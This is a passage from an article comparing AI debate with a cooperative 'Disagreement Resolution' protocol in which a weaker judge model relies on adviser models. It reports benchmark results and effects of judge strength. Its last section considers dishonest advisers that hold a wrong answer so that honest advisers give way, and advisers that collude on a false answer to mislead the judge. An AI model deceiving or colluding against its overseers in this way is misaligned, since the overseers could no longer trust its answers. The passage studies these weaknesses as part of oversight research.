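This is higher than *q* only if *t*/(*t* + *f*) is higher than *q*. Cooperation therefore helps more when the advisers' agreements are more reliable than the judge's own verdicts. A better judge raises *q* without making the agreements more reliable, so debate becomes the better choice once the judge is good enough.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge and GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, debate scored higher on one benchmark and Disagreement Resolution on the other. On SuperGPQA, accuracy was 68.3% with debate and 64.7% with Disagreement Resolution. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 34.7% with debate and 38.6% with Disagreement Resolution, although that gap could be chance.

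The researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge to test the pattern, and ranked the judges on each question set by their unaided scores. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from debaters arguing against each other.

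That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each average covers only three question sets and one pair of advisers. Unaided scores on these questions are also only a rough guide to ability, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, ranked above GPT-4o-mini on two of the three sets.

### If an adviser is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say, without testing it, that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. The experiments with hidden stories were based on the opposite assumption, since one debater always had to defend a wrong answer.

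Cooperative discussion is probably more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest adviser who argues for a wrong answer and never changes its position. A debate opponent can keep objecting until the end, but an honest adviser in a cooperative discussion may give way. If honest advisers switched at the rates in the table above, GPT-4o would almost certainly drop its right answer within five turns, and even Kimi would do so 79% of the time. The judge would then see both advisers agree on the wrong answer and, going by its record, would accept it.

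A zero-sum debate discourages two dishonest advisers from agreeing on a false answer in the first turn. Cooperative discussion lacks that protection, so it is better suited to advisers that make honest mistakes than to advisers that might deceive the judge.
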